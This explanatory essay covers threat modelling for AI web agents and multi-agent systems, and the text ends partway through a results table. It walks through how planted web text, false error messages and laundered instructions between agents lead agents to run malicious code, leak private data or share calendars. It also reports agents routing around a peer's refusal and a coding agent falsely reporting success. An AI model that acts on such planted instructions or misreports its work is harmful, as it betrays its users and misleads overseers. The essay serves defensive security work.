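# Interactions between AI web agents: the risks they add and when a threat model needs a separate multi-agent diagram

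## Web agents, threat models and data-flow diagrams

A web agent is a program in which a language model reads web pages and acts on them for a user. It can click links, fill in forms, send email and buy things. To work out how such a program might fail or how someone might abuse it, developers write a threat model, which describes the system, what can go wrong in it and what they do about each threat. They usually start from a data-flow diagram, which shows the system's processes, its data stores, the outside parties it deals with and the data moving between them.

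Web agents now often work with other agents, which raises the question of whether their threat models need a separate multi-agent diagram. The ordinary diagram has one box for the agent. A multi-agent diagram shows each agent as its own process and adds the messages, shared stores and authority that link them, so it takes more work to draw and keep up to date.

More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse, Meta's personal agent, within six weeks of its launch on September 8, 2026, and a quarter of them were using it daily (Osmonbekov, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, 2026). On December 2, OpenAI opened its rival agents, Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month; the cheapest plan with access had previously cost $100 (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026).

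### How a web agent does a task

Simone Onofri leads security work at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. His *Threat Modeling Agentic AI Web Browsers* (2025) uses the example of an employee in Barcelona who has to enter the local public holidays into W3C's personnel system. To do this by hand, the employee opens the Catalan government's website, notes the dates, logs in to the W3C site and types them in. A programmer might instead write a script that downloads the holiday data, takes the employee's credentials when it runs, and enters each date in the right place.

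With an AI agent, the employee only types a request: "insert in my W3C calendar the public holidays in Barcelona". The agent opens a browser window, finds the list and extracts the dates. Then it asks to use the employee's credentials inside its own browser to log in to the calendar.

Unlike the script, whose author fixed every step in advance, the agent works out its steps as it goes, in a loop of planning, acting and observing. It might plan to look for an official list of holidays, then act by loading the government's page. It observes the result by reading the DOM, the browser's live tree of everything on the page, which can differ from the HTML that the server sent. If the page shows last year's holidays, the agent plans to look for a link to this year's. Later it reaches a login form and goes back to the employee for permission. After typing the dates, it can read the calendar again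 to see whether they appear.

Two features of this loop matter for security. First, whatever the agent observes goes into the same model that picks its next action, and Onofri warns that language models cannot always tell legitimate input from malicious input. They may also respond differently to the same input, so one clean test run proves little. Second, once the agent is logged in, it can do whatever the employee can do in that calendar, which includes much more than adding holidays.

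The employee here is the agent's principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts.

### Three ways agents meet

Some agents interact inside one product. An orchestrator agent splits a task, decides which other agent acts next and reads their reports. Sub-agents carry out the parts of the task it assigns them. Onofri describes this arrangement as several specialised agents that interact autonomously. The user may see a single assistant without knowing how many agents are behind it, but the developer knows and can redesign the links between them.

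Other agents come from separate products and share a browser or a tool server. They may never exchange a message, but shared state still connects them. Shared state is anything that several agents can read or change, such as a browser login, a memory store or a shopping cart. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can work through a Chrome extension that opens tabs in the user's own browser and shares its login state, so the agent can reach any site where the user is signed in. A second agent in that browser would have the same logins. Meta's Muse instead runs on a dedicated virtual machine with its own browser, according to the company's *Introducing Muse* (2026). Separate machines keep two agents out of each other's tabs, but they don't help much if the user has connected both agents to the same mailbox, since each can then read what the other has sent.

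Tool servers create the same kind of link. Many agents reach them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for an agent to call outside tools and data sources. If two agents call the same server and it stores files or notes, one agent's output can become the other's input, even if neither developer planned it.

Agents acting for different principals can also meet on the web. In *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?*, Hylak (2026) distinguishes this from communication between sub-agents, giving the example of your agent talking to your boss's agent. He also cites a man who posted in September 2026 that he had asked his personal agent, from the startup Instinct, to ask his sister's agent for her Netflix code. In such an exchange, the sister's agent has to decide whether to hand over her credential, even if the siblings have not spoken. Osmonbekov reported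 that Meta is working with partners including Shopify and Walmart on a Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for how consumers' agents can securely deal with businesses' agents. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) already offers a standard way for agents to find and message one another.

A buyer's agent and a seller's agent act for principals who want different prices. Neither side's developer can inspect or change the other side's agent, so anyone modeling the interaction has to rely on assumptions about that agent.

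### Threat modelling in four questions

Threat modellers commonly work through four questions from the security engineer Adam Shostack's 2014 book on the subject, which Onofri uses as well. In substance they are:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. How will we respond to each threat?
4. Did we do a good job?

The answer to "What are we working on?" is a description of the system, normally a diagram with some prose. This description also sets the scope of the threat model, which for the calendar agent doesn't need to include the chips in the employee's laptop.

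The answers to "What can go wrong?" are threats, meaning things that may happen and would do harm if they did. In the burglary example from MDN's *Threat modeling*, a guide for web developers, the burglar is the threat, an unlocked window is a vulnerability, climbing through the window is the attack, and a strong deadbolt is a mitigation. For the calendar agent, the threat might be that a stranger gets the agent to alter the employee's records. The vulnerability is the model's weakness at telling page text from instructions. An attack would be planting a sentence on a page the agent will read, and one mitigation would be a calendar login that can add entries but never delete them.

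For the third question, W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft for people who write web standards, lists four responses to a threat: eliminate, reduce, transfer or accept it. The developers of the calendar agent could eliminate the threat by never giving the agent the login and having it give the employee a list of dates to type in. They could reduce it by making the employee confirm each entry. They could transfer part of it to the calendar's operator, who would then have to limit what an automated session may do. Or they could accept it if they think a wrong holiday is easy to notice and correct. Whoever transfers a threat should write down who is expected to handle it and why that is reasonable. Declaring a threat out of scope isn't a response under the W3C scheme, because the threat is still there.

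Modellers answer the last question by reviewing their work, and they repeat the exercise when the system changes. W3C prefers a manageable set of good threats to a huge list that nobody can work through, and it doesn't ask for completeness. Its version of the questions adds one about who may use the system or be affected by it. The answer would include, for instance, a colleague who plans the office rota from the calendar and has never used the agent.

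### The calendar task as a data-flow diagram

W3C's data-flow notation, which adapts Shostack's, has few symbols. An external entity is an autonomous party outside the system, preferably a person or organisation. A process is anything active that receives, changes or sends data. A data store keeps data, a flow moves it, and a data object is a self-contained item, such as a signed certificate, that travels along flows without losing its integrity. A trust boundary, usually drawn as a dashed line, marks where different authorities, privileges or responsibilities meet. If the line forms a closed loop, everything inside is in a container under one authority. W3C leaves attackers out of the diagram because describing them in too much detail biases the analysis towards the attackers the modeller imagined.

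For one agent doing the calendar task, the elements could be these:

| Element | Type | Part in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | External entity | Makes the request and grants use of the login |
| Government website | External entity | Supplies the page of holidays |
| Work calendar | External entity | Checks the login and stores the entries |
| Agent | Process | Plans, chooses each action and reads the result |
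| Agent's browser | Process | Loads pages and submits forms |
| Working notes | Data store | Hold the request and what the agent has read so far |
| Login store | Data store | Keeps the cookies that hold a session open |
| Session cookie | Data object | Shows the calendar that the employee has logged in |

The first flow carries the request from the employee to the agent. The agent sends a command to the browser, which fetches the holiday page and returns its contents. The agent adds them to its notes. Another flow carries a question about the login from the agent back to the employee. When the employee agrees, the browser sends the credentials to the calendar, receives a session cookie and puts it in the login store. The dates then travel from the notes through the agent and the browser into the calendar's form. A confirmation comes back along the same path, and the agent reports to the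 employee.

W3C's sample diagram of the web is simpler. It allows for a user that is a script or an AI, but treats the user as a black box either way. That is reasonable because the sample models web encryption. For a web agent, it would hide the part most likely to go wrong, so here the agent needs its own process. A more detailed diagram would also show the language model separately, since it often runs on another company's servers.

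One boundary encloses the agent, its browser and both stores, because they all operate with authority the employee has delegated. The employee is outside this boundary, which separates the person who makes decisions from the software that acts on them. The government website is also outside, across its own boundary, because it is entitled to publish holidays but not to access the employee's records. Another boundary separates the browser from the work calendar, which the employer controls. Credentials cross this boundary, so the calendar's operator has to decide what a valid login allows its holder to do.

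An ordinary browser also puts a boundary between websites. Under W3C's threat model for the web, sites that distrust one another should stay isolated unless the platform provides a controlled path between them. A script on the holiday page can't simply read the calendar in the next tab. But the agent reads the holiday page and then types into the calendar, and its notes connect the two in the diagram. Text from one site can therefore influence what happens on the other even when the browser's isolation is working perfectly.

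*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, compares attacks on agentic browsers to cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets hostile code to run inside a trusted page. In cross-site request forgery, a hostile page makes the browser send a request to another site under the user's login. Web developers spent years building defences against both. The firm attributes their return to agents that have the user's access to data and credentials without proper isolation.

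### STRIDE on one flow

STRIDE is a checklist of six threat types: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A modeller can check each element of the diagram, or each interaction between elements, against the six types. One such interaction is the flow between the government website and the agent, which passes through the browser.

Spoofing means posing as someone else. A lookalike site could turn up in the search results, and the agent could copy its dates as if they were genuine. The encryption certificate wouldn't prove the site is genuine, since many certificates show little more than that a site controls its web address. Tampering means changing data without permission. Encryption lets the browser detect changes made on the way from the server, but it doesn't protect against text that someone has put on the site itself, for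 example in a comment box.

Repudiation means denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise. If a wrong holiday appears in the calendar, the agent's developers can't tell whether the site published a wrong date or the agent misread a correct one unless they kept a copy of what the agent read.

Information disclosure can occur on this flow through outgoing requests, such as when an agent types the employee's name or workplace into the site's search box. This is easy to overlook because the data of interest seems to travel inwards. Denial of service can be as simple as a firewall that blocks automated browsers, a nuisance that Onofri mentions for scripts.

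Elevation of privilege means getting power that nobody granted. W3C also calls it expansion of authority, which fits agents better because an agent may never exceed its technical permissions. On this flow it takes the form of prompt injection, which is text placed in an agent's input that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. For example, the holiday page might contain an instruction to open the calendar and share it with an outside address. The agent has a login for the calendar that the website lacks. If the agent obeys, it becomes a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who doesn't have that authority. Prompt injection is the chief risk of any AI agent that acts in a browser, according to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*.

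The ordinary diagram works well for this attack. It includes the untrusted page, the boundary that the text crosses, the agent that reads it and the login that makes the text dangerous, so a modeller who follows the flow will find the problem. That is some evidence against drawing a more elaborate diagram by default. But STRIDE does not guarantee completeness, as W3C points out, and its prompts cover only what the modeller has drawn. The hostile text might instead arrive in a message from another agent with its own notes, logins and principal. Onofri's diagram shows an agentic browser "taken individually", with other agents and plug-ins as a single connection point at its edge. For systems of several agents, he suggests MAESTRO, a seven-layer threat-modelling method designed for them.

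## Why threat models miss interactions between agents

Onofri (2025) announced in September that he had started a threat model of agentic browsers for W3C's Threat Modeling Community Group, which he chairs. As of that December, W3C's draft covered a single agent, divided into four parts: the application the user interacts with, the model, the infrastructure that trains and runs the model, and the data behind it. The draft mentioned other agents among the agent's outside connections and as a route for prompt injection.

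The diagram has no element for other agents. Its only outside parties are "User" and "External Sources", and it shows a web browser where the text has other agents and plug-ins. A table gives an example of each of the six STRIDE threats, such as the hidden white-on-white text that made Bing's AI call a researcher a "time travel expert". In these examples, the attacker works through prompts, web pages or email, never through a second agent.

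The draft is unfinished, so its omission of other agents doesn't mean that anyone judged them unimportant. Its section on responses lists the four general options and recommends several layers of defence but gives no specific measures, and the section on reviewing the work was still blank. The group had already identified interactions between agents in Onofri's *Work Item* (June 2025), which lists four ways in which AI meets the browser. The last is the "Agentic Web", where agents talk to one another through protocols and also visit websites. Only the first, web features that call a language model, had a detailed threat model at the time. By December the group had begun work on agents that use a browser, but its repository had no threat model of the Agentic Web.

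W3C's wider threat model for the web has a similar mismatch. It opens by saying that people reach websites through a browser or "another agent acting on the user's behalf", but its tables define the user as a person and contain no AI agent. W3C's general reason for leaving things out is that a single model of the whole web would be either too abstract to guide anyone or too detailed to read. That is reasonable, but other agents are easier to leave out than most things, for several reasons.

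### Each step can pass its own check

Suppose three agents split the calendar task. A reader agent fetches the holiday page, an orchestrator turns the reader's report into instructions, and a clerk agent uses the employee's login to edit the calendar. Someone has added a sentence to the holiday page saying that calendars must be shared with a certain address to receive updates.

A modeller who checks each agent separately may find nothing wrong. The reader agent is allowed to read public pages and report what they contain. The orchestrator is allowed to assign work based on a report, and the clerk is allowed to change the calendar's settings when the orchestrator tells it to. But together they share the employee's calendar with a stranger. To find the problem, the modeller has to trace the sentence from the page to the login and then ask who wanted the calendar shared.

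Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, describe published attacks in which outside text passes through trusted agents to one that can run code or send email. Each hand-off can look valid to the agent that receives it, even though the request's origin, purpose or limits have been lost along the way. A filter on one agent doesn't solve this if the text can reach the same login by another route.

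Privacy can fail in the same way without any hostile text. For example, a user's travel agent might tell a hotel when the user will be away, while their shopping agent tells a shop where to deliver. Each disclosure is fine on its own, but anyone who obtains both knows when the user's house is empty.

Dividing the work also makes it harder for agents to notice problems. Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, point out that a sub-agent sees only a fragment of the task. It may not know whether a web address is the one the user asked for, or whether credentials belong on the current site. A single agent has both the request and the address in its context, so it can at least compare them.

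A multi-agent diagram shows which agents the same chain could run through, but someone who works through the diagram box by box can still miss it.

### The agents can change while the system runs

Developers usually draw the diagram before the system runs, when they may not know which agents will take part. An orchestrator can create extra sub-agents if a task turns out to be large. It can also use A2A to find an agent that belongs to someone else. If the employee asks for a trip to Barcelona, the orchestrator might deal with a hotel's booking agent that didn't exist when the developers drew their diagram.

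Ordinary diagrams can already handle some of this uncertainty. The "government website" in the calendar example stands for whichever site the agent finds, and one box could stand for any outside agent that the orchestrator discovers. Sub-agents that the orchestrator creates are harder to model because they may inherit its logins and notes. The modeller then has to record what each new agent receives and how its access to those things ends when it finishes. Yang and colleagues therefore want threat models to track changes in membership and authority during a run, as well as the attacker's starting position.

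The number of agents can matter too. Some designs have several agents vote or reach a consensus, on the theory that a few faulty ones can't outweigh the rest. A classical result in fault-tolerant computing guarantees agreement among *n* members only if fewer than *n*/3 are faulty, so seven agents can tolerate two faulty ones. If one of those two adds a faulty helper to the vote, three agents out of eight are faulty, and the guarantee no longer applies. A threat model that relies on the vote therefore also needs a rule about who can add voters.

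Developers can find almost no research on what tends to go wrong when unfamiliar agents join a system. Yang and colleagues examined 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems, and 42 of them fix the set of agents in advance. The other two allow some agents to create more, but under a single administrator.

### Nobody controls both ends

When a man's personal agent asks his sister's agent for her Netflix code, the message looks the same whether he asked for the code or his agent got the instruction from a hostile web page. Her agent's developer can't inspect his agent to find out which, and his agent's developer can't see what her agent does with the message. If the code ends up with a stranger, each company has a log of only its own side of the exchange.

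Each company can draw the other's agent as an external entity, which is accurate because the company doesn't control it. But the diagram then leaves out that agent's notes, tools and logins, so the modeller will tend to list threats only on the company's own side, which is drawn in detail.

The usual responses to a threat also become harder. In the calendar example, the developers could transfer a threat to the calendar's operator because they knew who that was and could ask for a restricted login. They may not know who operates a stranger's agent, which leaves them nobody to transfer the threat to. They can still write down an assumption, for instance that messages from outside agents never count as permission to disclose a credential, and build their own agent so that it doesn't depend on the other agent behaving well.

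Companies don't always cooperate even when a flaw affects only one product. Trail of Bits didn't name the agentic browsers it had attacked because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure. A joint threat model for two competing products would require much more cooperation.

### Research on browser agents concentrates on hostile pages

Trail of Bits also published a general threat model with its January 2026 attacks. It has four trust zones. The chat context is where the agent keeps its conversation and working state, and third-party servers run the language model. Browsing origins are the sites the user deals with, each a separate zone with its own private data. The external network is the rest of the internet, including pages that attackers control. Data can move between these zones in four ways that it shouldn't:

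| Violation | Movement of data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | Untrusted text enters the chat context | The agent loads a page with instructions planted in it |
| CTX_IN | Private data from a site enters the chat context | The agent reads a page that requires the user's login |
| REV_CTX_IN | Data from the chat context changes the user's state on a site | The agent opens a link that signs the user in to the attacker's account |
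| CTX_OUT | Data from the chat context leaves in a request | The agent opens a web address that contains the user's name |

An attacker does more damage by combining them. In one demonstration, the researchers sent a malicious direct message to an Instagram account. When the user asked for a summary of the latest message, the agent followed the instructions in it and sent the attacker contact names or parts of other messages.

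None of the four zones is for another agent, and the threat model has only one chat context. This affects the defences as well as the list of attacks. Trail of Bits suggests extending the browser's same-origin policy, which keeps sites apart, to agents. Each chat session would keep a list of the sites whose content the agent has loaded. The agent could send requests anywhere if the list is empty, and only to the listed site if there is one. If there are more, it could send none, because nobody can tell which site influenced the model's output.

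This rule would stop a single agent from doing the calendar task, since the agent couldn't contact the calendar after reading the holiday page. A developer might get around this by using two agents. The first reads the page and sends a summary to the second, which has loaded no sites in its own session. The second agent's list of sites is empty, so the rule lets it contact any site, even though its instructions may have come from the hostile page. To prevent this, the first agent would have to send its list with the summary, but a developer thinking about one chat context has no particular reason to add that.

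Other work on browser agents assumes much the same attacker. In the browser tests of *DoomArena* (2025), a framework for testing agents, the agent and the user are benign, while an attacker buys advertising space. The attacker puts instructions in the advertisements' image descriptions, which agents read but people don't see. Lee, Keum and colleagues, in *Site Isolation is Dead*, assume an attacker who lures the victim's agent to a website and exploits a bug in the browser process that displays the site. From there, the attacker can forge messages to the process that runs the agent. Both browsers and all seven extensions they tested were vulnerable.

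*WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers*, from May 2026, argues that earlier threat models considered only prompt injection and missed the tricks that websites have long used on people. It treats the agent as a confused deputy that can't distinguish the steps of its task from an ordinary web attack. The paper lists 20 attacks, 18 of which were implemented. Ten older web threats re-emerged, often in a stronger form, and a further study reproduced 14 attacks on four major language models. This is a much fuller account of what a web page can do to an agent, but the danger it describes still comes from web content.

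Six months later, *Harness Matters* (2026) still sorted earlier attacks on web agents into those from malicious users and those from untrusted websites. Malla and Siby found that most security studies of multi-agent systems, in turn, use general-purpose agents instead of web agents. Even AgentWebBench, a benchmark in which the user's agent interacts with agents on different websites, has only one agent on the user's side.

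It makes sense to start with hostile pages, because they are easy to build and rerun and any web agent has to deal with them. It's also hard to say how much danger interactions between agents add. Yang and colleagues identified 21 evaluations of failures that could also occur with one agent, and only six ran the single-agent version for comparison. The other 15 can show that an attack works on a group, but not that the group made it worse. Developers have therefore had little evidence that a threat model without other agents would miss much additional risk.

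### What existing frameworks cover

Developers can get ready-made lists of threats from published security frameworks. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scores 16 of these frameworks against 193 threats. The paper responds to a request for information from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

To produce the first list of threats, the researchers gave a generative AI model an 86-chapter description of how multi-agent systems work. They had it look for threats in each part and explain how each threat differed from the known risks of a single AI model. This yielded about 1,700 candidates, which the researchers eventually organised into 193 items in nine categories. They write in the abstract that domain experts validated the threats, but they describe a review by one person, an NVIDIA-certified professional in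 agentic AI.

Each framework received a score from 1 to 3 on each item:

- 1 means minimal guidance.
- 2 means moderate, indirect coverage.
- 3 means a direct and specific mitigation.

The scale starts at 1, so an average near 1 is close to the worst possible result. Across all 16 frameworks, the lowest category average was 1.231, for non-determinism, the tendency of these systems to respond differently to the same input. Data leakage was next lowest at 1.340. Memory poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts what agents store for later use, had the highest average, at only 1.578.

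The best framework overall came from the Agentic Security Initiative of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers. It "covered" 65.3% of the threats, meaning that it scored at least 2 on 126 of the 193. Only 28 of those scores were 3s, or 14.5% of the whole list. The average score shows how thin much of this coverage is:

(28 × 3 + 98 × 2 + 67 × 1) / 193 ≈ 1.80

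This falls short of the average of 2 that the researchers set as a minimum.

The 65.3% figure seems to contradict the claim in their abstract that no framework "achieves majority coverage of any single category". Taken literally, that claim can't be right, because OWASP's framework couldn't cover 65.3% of the total if it covered half or less of every category. Its average score on the 19 identity and provenance threats is 2.16, which is possible only if it scored 2 or 3 on at least 11 of them.

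The statement makes more sense as a description of all 16 frameworks together. In a caption, Nguyen and colleagues write that a category needs an average score of 1.6 for most frameworks to cover it meaningfully, and no category reaches that average. A developer who picks the OWASP framework will find at least indirect guidance on about two-thirds of the listed threats, but should expect much less from a framework picked at random.

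The low averages probably exaggerate the problem, though. The researchers told the AI model to leave out risks that NIST publications already addressed, then scored NIST's own risk management framework against the resulting list. Several of the 16 documents had other purposes, such as setting ethical policy for the US Department of Defense, or date from 2023, before such systems were common. Some of the threats also matter little to web agents. Every framework scored 1 on five items, and three of those concern specialised planning algorithms. Another is a catch-all called "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", which would be hard for any framework to address specifically. Nguyen and colleagues describe the threats as plausible attacks, not necessarily confirmed flaws in any product.

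### Guidance that modellers could already use

A lack of guidance doesn't fully explain why threat models miss interactions between agents, because methods for multi-agent systems have existed since early 2025. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published MAESTRO that February, and OWASP has its own guide. Researchers on browser agents knew about this work by May, when *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) cited MAESTRO. Onofri also recommended MAESTRO that year.

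Threat models miss interactions between agents partly because developers don't look for a multi-agent method until they notice an interaction. The developers of two browser extensions may each correctly believe that their product has one agent, so neither has an obvious reason to open a guide to multi-agent systems, even if a user installs both and the extensions share every login in the browser.

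## How a web page can redirect a group of agents

In the three-agent version of the calendar task, the orchestrator uses the other agents' reports to decide which agent acts next. Only the reader agent opens web pages, so a page can't reach the orchestrator directly, but it can influence that decision by changing what the reader reports.

### Data and metadata

The orchestrator asks the reader agent for the holiday dates and gets back a report. If the report contains the dates, the orchestrator passes them to the clerk agent, which has the calendar login. If the report contains an error, the orchestrator changes its plan, perhaps by sending the reader agent to another site or bringing in a different agent, such as one that can run code to open a file that is hard to open.

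*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes between the data and metadata that agents exchange. Data is the content an agent produces, here the list of dates. Metadata includes status reports, error messages, progress updates and other information that guides the system's next step.

False data might put a wrong holiday in the calendar, but false metadata can bring in an agent that the task never needed, along with its tools and logins. Data and metadata often appear in the same piece of text, and the language model reading it can't reliably tell them apart. A web page can exploit this by including text that looks like an error message. When the agent reading the page repeats that text, the orchestrator treats it as the agent's own report of what went wrong.

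Triedman and colleagues call this attack control-flow hijacking, after "control flow", the programming term for the order in which a program carries out its steps. The orchestrator can't simply ignore errors, because much of its job is adapting to them.

### The attack as a change of path

The formal model treats a multi-agent system as a directed graph:

MAS = (A, C)

Here A is the set of agents and C is the set of connections along which they pass information. Each run of the system produces an action trace, which lists the agents' actions in order. An honest run of the calendar task might have this trace:

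orchestrator assigns search → reader opens page → orchestrator reads report → clerk enters dates

An attacker who controls only the page can't affect anything before the reader opens it. After that, the rest of the trace can consist of steps the attacker chose:

orchestrator assigns search → reader opens hostile page → orchestrator reads false error → code agent runs hostile file

Every message in the hijacked run uses a connection that the developers built on purpose, so a list of which agents may contact each other would not reveal the attack.

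The connections between agents can follow several patterns, or topologies. In a round robin, agents take turns in a fixed order. With a central orchestrator, one agent picks which agent acts next. Some orchestrators also use a ledger, a record of the task's progress kept outside the agents. A false error can change what the code agent does on its turn even in a round robin, where no agent chooses who acts next, because each agent sees part of what the others have done.

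### Tests on 2025 models

Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems: AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. They ran AutoGen in three versions. Magentic-One has an orchestrator with a ledger, Selector has an orchestrator without one, and Round-Robin runs the agents in a fixed order. The models came from OpenAI and Google, although Crew AI worked only with OpenAI's.

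In the main test, the user asked the system to look at a web page. The page led the system to download a file and run it as a program, which would have given the attacker remote control of the computer. The researchers changed the code-running agent to write a unique marker instead of running the program. For each combination of set-up and model, they tried two wordings of the user's request with each of three styles of false error message, and ran each variant ten times, for a total of 60 runs.

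The table shows the share of runs in which the attack succeeded. The last column covers ordinary prompt injection with three templates from earlier research.

| Set-up | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Ordinary injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 0% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | Not reported |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 1% |
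| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | Not tested | Not tested | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 0% |

The paper gives average success rates of 45% to 64% for the five set-ups, but its figures for each model average roughly 49% to 77%. The researchers probably swapped the three AutoGen averages for the web attack with those for a separate test, in which a malicious file was already on the user's computer. The averages printed for each test match the results of the other.

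The attack also worked when the researchers replaced the page with a screenshot of it. The three AutoGen versions ran the hostile code in 27% to 36% of these runs on average. A filter that checks only a page's text would miss an attack delivered as an image.

These models are now several generations old, so the rates don't describe current products. In the comparison with ordinary injection, false error messages worked far better than older attack text, but the baselines didn't include a single agent that could both read the page and run code. Without that test, it's hard to say how much the division into several agents contributed to the attacks' success.

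### Why refusals did not stop the attack

The OpenAI models often refused to run such code when the user asked for it directly. GPT-4o refused 72% of these requests and never carried one out, while GPT-4o mini refused 86% and carried out 6%. Yet systems built on GPT-4o ran the hostile code in 58% to 90% of the web attacks. The Gemini models never refused a direct request.

A hijacked run spreads its purpose across several messages, which makes that purpose harder to recognize than in a direct request. The reader reports an error, the orchestrator sees a file that the user wants and an apparent way to open it, and the code agent receives a routine instruction from its own orchestrator. Each agent becomes a confused deputy, unknowingly using its access to serve the page's author.

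Even when one agent refuses outright, the other agents can treat the refusal as another obstacle to work around. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the malicious program. The file-reading agent then wrote its own version, with a comment warning that nobody should run it, and the code executor ran it.

In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the danger and put warnings in the code but reported success to the orchestrator. The orchestrator acted on this metadata rather than the data containing the warnings, and told the agent to run the code.

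Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether models treat a request differently when it comes from another agent. They used three routes to give 18 models instructions to install malware. Seventeen models complied at least once when the instructions were in the user's prompt, and 15 when the instructions were in a document that the agent looked up. All 18 complied when another agent passed on the instructions, including Llama 4, which had not complied through either of the other routes.

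The researchers conclude that models trust other agents too readily, but their results better support the weaker claim that a model may refuse a request in one role and accept it in another. The receiving agent's only job was to carry out instructions, so it might have obeyed them regardless of the sender. The researchers also counted a model as vulnerable if the attack succeeded at least once in up to 18 runs, so the 100% figure doesn't mean that the attack worked every time.

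### Later attacks on orchestrators

A developer might try to limit the damage with access control, so that agents can only reach data the current user may see. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent that could send email. The database had a public table and a private one with employees' social security numbers. The attacker couldn't read the private table but could place text in the public one.

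The attack takes effect when a user with more access asks an innocent question. The database agent reads the planted text and fetches the private numbers, which this user's privileges allow. It reports them to the orchestrator along with a supposed next step, and the orchestrator tells the notification agent to email the numbers to the attacker. The access rules work as designed, because they check who is using the system but not who originated the request.

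Four of the five models leaked data in the main test. GPT-4.1 mini leaked data about once in 4 to 9 requests, and GPT-4.1 about once in 17 to 56. The reasoning model o4-mini leaked data about once in 500 requests, and only in one configuration. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack in the main test, but it occasionally copied private data into the public table in a variant without the notification agent.

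With GPT-4.1 mini in the sub-agents and Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator, the attack succeeded about once in every 6 to 16 requests. The database agent had paraphrased the planted instruction in its report, so the original wording, which might have looked suspicious, never reached the orchestrator. With the models swapped, the attack never succeeded in four of the six configurations and took at least 84 requests in the other two. The most careful model therefore helps more in the sub-agents that read outside text than as the orchestrator.

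Naik and colleagues also tested the database agent alone against an attacker who didn't know the database's structure. GPT-4.1 leaked data in about one in 167 to 250 requests when alone, but in one in 34 to 56 as part of the full group. o4-mini showed the opposite pattern, leaking occasionally when alone and never in the group. The tests had slightly different goals, because a lone database agent can't send email and had to copy the data to the public table instead. They therefore don't cleanly measure the effect of adding agents, but they suggest that testing a model alone doesn't reliably predict how it will behave in a group.

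Metadata about the agents themselves can also be false. Agents that find each other through A2A publish descriptions of their identity and abilities, and an orchestrator may use these to choose between them. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when these descriptions are wrong. They tested eight orchestrators, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Moonshot's Kimi-K3, in 16 combinations with the software that runs the agents and relays their messages. In each task, one of four sub-agents had a risky goal and the other three worked for the user.

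Swapping the sub-agents' model-family labels nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the risky agent's response. When another sub-agent contradicted that response, the orchestrator still acted on it in 72.0% of cases on average. In tasks where the orchestrator had to consult all four sub-agents, a safer response was available 84.0% of the time but decided the outcome only 25.0% of the time.

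The benchmark can change a label without changing the model behind it, but the paper's worked examples change both, so they can't isolate the label's effect. Of the defences, hiding the labels helped most consistently. Asking the orchestrator to verify before acting helped only when the surrounding software returned enough of the sub-agents' findings.

### Protecting each agent separately

Another approach keeps outside text away from the part of the agent that plans. CaMeL, a defence from 2025, does this with two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program that fixes which tools the agent may call and when. A quarantined model processes outside text, for example by summarising it, but can't call tools. A hostile page may affect which of the program's branches runs, but it can't add a step.

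Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that using CaMeL in every agent does not make the group secure. In their demonstration, a user asked an orchestrator to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the information to an outsider.

The database agent and the orchestrator followed their original plans. But the orchestrator put the summary into its instruction to the notification agent, which treats the orchestrator as its user. The notification agent's privileged model so received the planted text as part of a trusted request and added the email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

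They also prove that the problem is general in systems where agents call one another as tools and each sub-agent has one parent. Their security property, control-flow integrity, requires that trusted information alone, such as the user's request, determines the plan of possible tool calls. Suppose one agent has a tool that returns untrusted text:

- If this agent has a sub-agent, some task will have it use the text in an instruction to that sub-agent.
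- If it has a parent, some task will have the parent read its reply and call it again with an instruction based on that reply.

In both cases, untrusted text helps determine an agent's plan, so the system lacks control-flow integrity. The proof assumes that users can request such tasks. A developer could prevent those requests only by making the system much less useful.

The multi-CaMeL defense splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. Anything that came from a tool has to go in the variables, which the receiving agent's privileged model can't read. In the calendar task, the orchestrator would attach whatever the reader had found and tell the clerk to enter the attached dates. If the attachment also contained a sentence about sharing the calendar, the clerk's privileged model would never read it. The software that runs the agents enforces the split, so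 the split doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

To measure security, the researchers adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark for single agents, by dividing its tools among two to four sub-agents and adding an orchestrator. Each of five models faced 949 attacks under each level of protection:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
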